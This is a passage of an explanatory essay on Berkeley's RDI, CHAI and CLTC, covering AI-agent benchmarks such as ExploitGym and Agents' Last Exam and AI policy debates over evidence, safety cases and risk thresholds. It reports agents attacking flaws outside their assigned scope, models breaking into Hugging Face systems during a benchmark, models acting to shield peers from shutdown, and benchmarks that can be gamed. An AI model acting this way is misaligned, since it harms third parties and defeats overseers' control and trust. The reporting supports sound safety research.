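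ExploitGym belongs to RDI more clearly than the earlier papers do. Berkeley RDI presents it as the center's work with outside partners, and Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026) says RDI researchers led it. One partner was the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy, where a team had started on a similar idea and joined the CyberGym researchers after a CyberGym researcher gave a talk there. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google provided access to models and commented on the design. RDI also used CyberGym as the cybersecurity test in a spring 2026 competition for AI agents, so some of Song's research has become part of the center's teaching and events.

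### Agents' Last Exam and the benchmark audit

Not all of RDI's benchmarks are about safety. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han et al., 2026) is designed to measure whether agents can do economically valuable work. The paper lists UC Berkeley as the leading institution and Song as one of its two contacts. The benchmark has 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, from manufacturing to law. More than 250 experts helped build it, mostly by contributing projects they had already finished. Those projects had taken them days or weeks, whereas MMLU's multiple-choice questions take seconds.

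An agent has up to five hours to work on a virtual computer with the software a professional would use. A program then checks the result against the expert's version. In many tasks, the work scores zero if it doesn't meet a basic condition, such as a machine part having no collisions in its cutting path.

GPT-5.5, working through OpenAI's Codex, had the highest overall pass rate, at 24.0 percent. Claude Fable 5, working through Claude Code, passed 22.0 percent. No agent passed more than one of the 38 hardest tasks. These scores are from June 2026 and include no GPT-6 model, so current agents probably do better. Sun and colleagues examined the failures of an older Claude model and found that about three-quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing a poor approach.

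This is mainly a test of capability. It can help governments and employers prepare for changes in the job market, but it doesn't measure whether an agent is honest or hard to misuse. The design does reflect a security researcher's habits, since the team published only 150 of the tasks and plans to rotate them so that developers can't train their models on the whole exam.

Such precautions matter because many benchmarks are easy to cheat. In April 2026 RDI audited eight well-known agent benchmarks and found that an agent could score highly on all of them without doing the tasks.

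### Where RDI's work becomes alignment research

The audit is as relevant to Steinhardt's work as to Song's. A weak scoring rule is a security problem because a person could deliberately exploit it to top a leaderboard. It could also lead to reward hacking, in which a model trained to raise its score learns to exploit the rule by itself.

ExploitGym produced a mild example. Mythos obtained 226 flags but used the intended flaw for only 157 of them, and GPT-5.5 went outside the task even more often. The agents usually found an easier flaw nearby, but in a few cases they decided that the assigned flaw was unusable and looked for something else to attack. Wang and colleagues treat this mainly as evidence of skill, but it also shows that an agent can pursue a task's goal while ignoring its limits.

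A more serious case followed in July 2026. OpenAI was running the ExploitGym benchmark on its own models, with their usual safeguards off, when the models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Decipher, they were trying to solve the benchmark. Hugging Face faced an ordinary intrusion, but for OpenAI it was also an alignment failure, because no one had told the models to attack another company. In such a case, the threat model has to include the AI system itself, so the distinction between Song's starting point and CHAI's has little practical use. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the company's newer hacking model as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set, which is an alignment goal for a security product.

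RDI has also studied shutdown, the subject of the off-switch game, in a setting with no attacker. Its 2026 study, *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, found that all eight models it examined sometimes acted to protect another model from shutdown. Other researchers later repeated the work with five of the models and saw the same tendency. This is alignment research, but its method differs from CHAI's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved what a robot would do if its only goal were to do what was best for a person, while RDI observed models that nobody had built to meet that condition.

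## How does RDI's policy work compare with that of CLTC and CHAI?

RDI does not appear to have a policy program. Song advises governments as a professor, usually with colleagues from other universities, and RDI mostly contributes measurements of what AI systems can do. CLTC's AI Security Initiative exists to produce policy research and guidance. CHAI has a few policy specialists. It lists one fellow who studies AI governance and the world economy, and another, Michael Cohen, who has worked on regulation to stop advanced AI agents from causing human extinction. But Russell and CHAI's affiliates have the most visible roles in public policy.

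### Song's case for evidence-based policy

Song's main policy text is *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, by Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, which 17 researchers signed in September 2024. Song and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford have asterisks by their names, probably because they led the work or answer questions about it. The text lists Song's affiliation only as UC Berkeley.

The signers wrote it during a dispute over SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most expensive AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill a few days later. The signers took the dispute as a sign that researchers disagreed about which risks mattered most, when they might appear and who should deal with them. They argued that "highly committal policy" should have to meet a "high evidentiary standard", but defined neither phrase. A ban on certain models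 would presumably count as highly committal, while a duty to report accidents probably would not.

They set five priorities. The first is to understand risks better by studying marginal risk, the harm that AI adds to what people could already do with tools such as search engines. If a chatbot gives a scammer nothing that a quick search wouldn't, its marginal risk is small, even if the scam does great damage. The second is transparency about how developers build and test advanced models. The signers suggested a registry of capable models but noted that no solid evidence supported the computing-power thresholds that American and European rules used to decide which models to cover.

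The third priority is an early warning system that combines laboratory tests of dangerous abilities with reports of real misuse. The fourth is defense, which is close to Song's own research. It includes new ways to build safe AI and better protection for computer systems that attackers might target. The fifth is to reduce the split between researchers who want strict regulation against extreme risks and those who want none.

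The result would be a blueprint matching possible conditions to policy responses. For example, lawmakers could agree in advance that if tests show a model can break into well-defended computers, its developer must restrict access to it. People who disagree about whether this will happen soon could still agree on what to do if it does.

### The objection that evidence can come too late

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argued that too high a standard of evidence can leave some risks neglected. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot had threatened users in 2023. Some harms, such as subtle bias in a model's choice of words, are also harder to measure than others, such as openly hateful statements. And a new kind of disaster leaves no evidence until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger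 launched successfully nine times before it was destroyed on its tenth launch. A government that waits for strong evidence will therefore tend to act on the risks that are easiest to study, which may not be the worst ones.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition labels is a process rule. Weak evidence can be a good reason to delay the ban, but it is a reason to adopt the labeling rule now, because the rule produces the missing information at a fairly low cost.

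They propose 15 goals for such rules in AI, including registration of advanced models, risk assessments by outsiders and reports of serious incidents. By their count, the European Union had fully met nine of the goals in February 2025 and the United States only one. They accept that documentation is a burden, but point out that leading developers have already voluntarily promised some of the most demanding parts.

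They also complain that the 2024 text's milestones are too vague for anyone to know when they have been reached. For instance, the text calls for a taxonomy of risks, although a large one already existed. They further object that the text did not disclose that five of its 17 signers had ties to companies. One of the five was then Meta's vice president of AI research. Song was not among them, but the same concern would apply to her policy writing now that she is a Meta executive, unless she discloses the post.

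The complaint about vagueness is fair. The two sides are closer on the main objection than they seem, because the 2024 signers also wanted transparency and reports of harm. But the signers mostly treated these as questions for further study, while Casper and colleagues wanted governments to require them straight away.

### The *Science* article

In July 2025, Song, Bommasani and 18 others published an article in *Science* that made the 2024 program more specific. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), Bommasani said that the aim was for policy to speed up the production of evidence, so that governments would not be "paralyzed by the lack of high-quality evidence". Three of the proposals are especially concrete:

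- **Testing before release.** Governments should give companies reasons to let outsiders test their models first. The published results should include the testers' time and level of access. RDI's longer runs of ExploitGym later showed why the time matters.
- **Transparency.** Companies should disclose more about how they reduce risks, to the public as well as to governments.
- **Protection for outside researchers.** A "safe harbor" would shield people who test AI systems in good faith. To find out whether a model can be misused, a researcher often has to get around its safeguards. This usually breaks the company's terms of service, so the researcher could lose access or face legal action.

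Security researchers already have some protection of this kind in the United States, so the idea fits Song's background. It would also help lesser-known groups. RDI had permission to run ExploitGym without safety filters, but those groups might not get the same permission.

The article addresses the worry about delay. It acknowledges that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used scientific uncertainty to hold off regulation, and it cites Casper and colleagues on the misuse of evidence-based policy. It argues that when evidence is weak, governments should adopt measures that produce more of it rather than do nothing. This position accepts most of the case for process rules, but it leaves open when weak evidence would justify a substantive rule, such as blocking the release of a model that might help someone make a biological weapon.

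The article also comes closest to being an RDI publication, because it lists the center as Song's second affiliation, but all its authors wrote in a personal capacity. The 2024 text does not mention RDI. Both facts suggest that the policy program is Song's own work with colleagues.

People connected with CHAI are on both sides of the debate. Emma Pierson, one of its core faculty, signed the 2024 text and the *Science* article. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a CHAI affiliate and former justice of the California Supreme Court, signed the article. But David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who co-wrote the objection, also have ties to CHAI. Krueger is an affiliate, and Hadfield-Menell was a doctoral student there when he worked on the off-switch game. The disagreement seems to have been friendly, since Casper and colleagues thank both Song and Bommasani for discussions.

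### What Song and Russell asked for together

A year before the evidence-based text, Song co-wrote a paper with much stronger demands. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) warned in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* that people could irreversibly lose control of advanced AI systems. Five of the 25 authors were Berkeley professors: Song, Russell, Abbeel, Dragan and Trevor Darrell, who works on computer vision. Krueger was also an author. *Science* published the final version in May 2024.

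The paper recommends that large technology companies and public funders spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. It calls for incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and mandatory registration of advanced systems. It also recommends giving outside auditors access to a model's internal workings from the start of its development. Under its proposals, governments would be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, and to halt it if worrying abilities appear.

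Bengio and colleagues put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to produce a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system will stay within acceptable limits. Aircraft makers already do something similar. A safety case for an AI model might identify hacking as a hazard, describe the safeguards and give test results showing that they work. If the developer could not make the case, the government would not have to prove that the model was dangerous.

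The safety-case approach is hard to reconcile with the 2024 text, under which policymakers need strong evidence of a risk before they take highly committal steps. If tests of a new model are inconclusive, the developer has not met its burden under the safety-case approach, but the government may not have enough evidence to impose strict limits under the 2024 standard.

Both texts make policy conditional. In the 2023 paper, Bengio and colleagues want strict requirements to take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and to relax if progress slows, which resembles the 2024 blueprint. Someone could consistently support both by treating a dangerous test result as the strong evidence that justifies strict rules. But Bengio and colleagues also warn that tests can reveal a dangerous ability but can't rule one out, so they ask for large safety margins. The 2024 blueprint has no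 comparable rule for cases where a test might have missed something.

Both are group statements, and Song may not agree equally with every sentence in them, so they are weak evidence that her views changed between 2023 and 2024.

### CLTC's guidance for organizations

CLTC's AI Security Initiative mostly writes for people who manage AI risks in companies or public agencies. Its main product is the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile* (2025), which adapts general risk-management standards to general-purpose AI and comes with a shorter guide for beginners. According to CITRIS's *Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics*, version 1.1 was the first annual update. Its co-authors include Newman and Madkour of CLTC, Brandie Nonnecke, and Dan Hendrycks, a former student of Song and Steinhardt. BAIR does less of this kind of work, but its Responsible AI Initiative produced a separate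 guide with Berkeley's business school.

In February 2026 the initiative launched a risk management profile for AI agents at a public event, which Bay Area Science announced in *Introducing the Agentic AI Risk Management Profile*. CLTC and RDI now both work on AI agents, but RDI builds tests for them while CLTC advises on how to manage them.

The initiative also works on thresholds for intolerable risk. In May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define the point at which a severe risk from a model would be intolerable unless they reduced it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) describes how a company or a government could set such thresholds. Russell took part in the consultations. The first draft covered only malicious uses, but the final version also covers harms such as discrimination and economic disruption.

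The following example applies their main recommendations to a model that is good at hacking. The numbers and the order of the steps are invented for illustration.

1. The company measures the model's hacking ability with benchmarks and with experts who try to misuse it.
2. It compares the model with a base case. Suppose that 50 criminal groups each attack one hospital a year. With existing tools, each has a 1 percent chance of success, so the expected number of successful attacks is 0.5 a year. The company estimates that the model would raise the chance to 4 percent, or 2 successful attacks a year. The model therefore adds 1.5.
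3. It estimates the damage. At $20 million per attack, the extra cost is $30 million a year. It also describes harms that are hard to price, such as delayed operations.
4. It considers how wrong the estimate could be. If the true chance of success with the model were 8 percent, the model would add 3.5 attacks a year.
5. It consults people outside the company about what would be intolerable. Suppose they settle on more than 2 extra attacks a year.
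6. It adds a margin of safety and sets its own threshold at 1. The best estimate of 1.5 is below the intolerable level but above this threshold, so the company does not release the model yet.
7. It adds safeguards and has to show that they work. If they cut the chance of success to 2 percent, the model adds only 0.5 attacks a year and the company can release it.

A benchmark such as ExploitGym helps only with the first step. A high score is evidence of a model's skill, but it does not show how many criminals would use the model or what they could already do without it. Raman and colleagues make the more general point that a model's capability is an imperfect measure of the risk it poses. Song advises legislators on a different kind of question, such as whether the law should require the company to publish its tests.

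The method's weak point is that its inputs are uncertain. Nobody knows how many groups would attack a hospital, and a small change in the assumed chance of success can reverse the decision. Raman and colleagues accept that estimates for rare disasters can produce a very wide range instead of a clear cutoff. They still recommend "good, not perfect" thresholds, and would rather err on the side of safety than wait for better data. This puts CLTC closer to the extreme-risks paper than to the 2024 text, although the initiative shares the idea of measuring risk against what people could do without AI.

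CLTC has since moved further into Song's field. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks, which are models that link uncertain events so that evidence about one changes the probability of the others. In the hospital example, a higher benchmark score would raise the estimated chance of a successful attack, and so the expected damage. RDI's measurements could be useful inputs to such a model.

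### The California and international reports

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked Cuéllar, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Jennifer Chayes, a Berkeley dean, for advice on regulating advanced AI. The result was *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues. Song was one of five senior advisers, and Newman and Nonnecke reviewed the draft.

The California report recommends transparency, protection for whistleblowers, outside evaluation and a system for reporting harm. It also says that evidence can include simulations and historical cases, as well as harms that have already happened. That partly answers Casper and colleagues, because a government following this advice would not have to wait for a disaster to act.

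The *International AI Safety Report* summarizes research for governments and makes no policy recommendations. Song and Russell were senior advisers to the interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), by Mindermann, Privitera and colleagues, and to the first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Russell also advised the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, but Song is not on its list of contributors. Newman was in the writing group with Bommasani and Casper.

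The table shows who from the Berkeley groups worked on five of these documents.

| Document | Song | CHAI faculty and affiliates | CLTC staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme-risks paper, Bengio and colleagues | Author | Russell, Abbeel, Dragan, Krueger and Gillian Hadfield, authors | None |
| 2024 evidence text, Bommasani and colleagues | Author | Pierson, author | None |
| *Science* article, 2025 | Author | Pierson and Cuéllar, authors | None |
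| California report, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues | Senior adviser | Cuéllar, co-lead; Gillian Hadfield and Nonnecke, reviewers | Newman, reviewer |
| International report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues | Not listed | Russell, senior adviser; Cuéllar, informal reviewer | Newman, writing group |

Steinhardt is not named as a contributor to any of the five.

### Positions on California's bills

The 2024 text mentions SB 1047 only as an example of disagreement and takes no side. It is hard to find a separate statement by Song for or against the bill. Russell publicly supported the bill in an August 2024 letter with Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the law professor Lawrence Lessig. According to CNAS, the California legislature has consulted CLTC's Newman on AI, though this does not show what she thought of any particular bill.

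The next major bill, SB 53, was weaker and focused on transparency. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* describes it as an attempt to put the working group's recommendations into law without alarming the industry. Bruce Reed of the nonprofit Common Sense Media also credited the working group in a press release from the office of Senator Wiener, who sponsored the bill. Newsom signed it in September 2025. Song therefore contributed indirectly to the law by advising on the California report, but this was not an endorsement of SB 53, and the report took no position on any bill.
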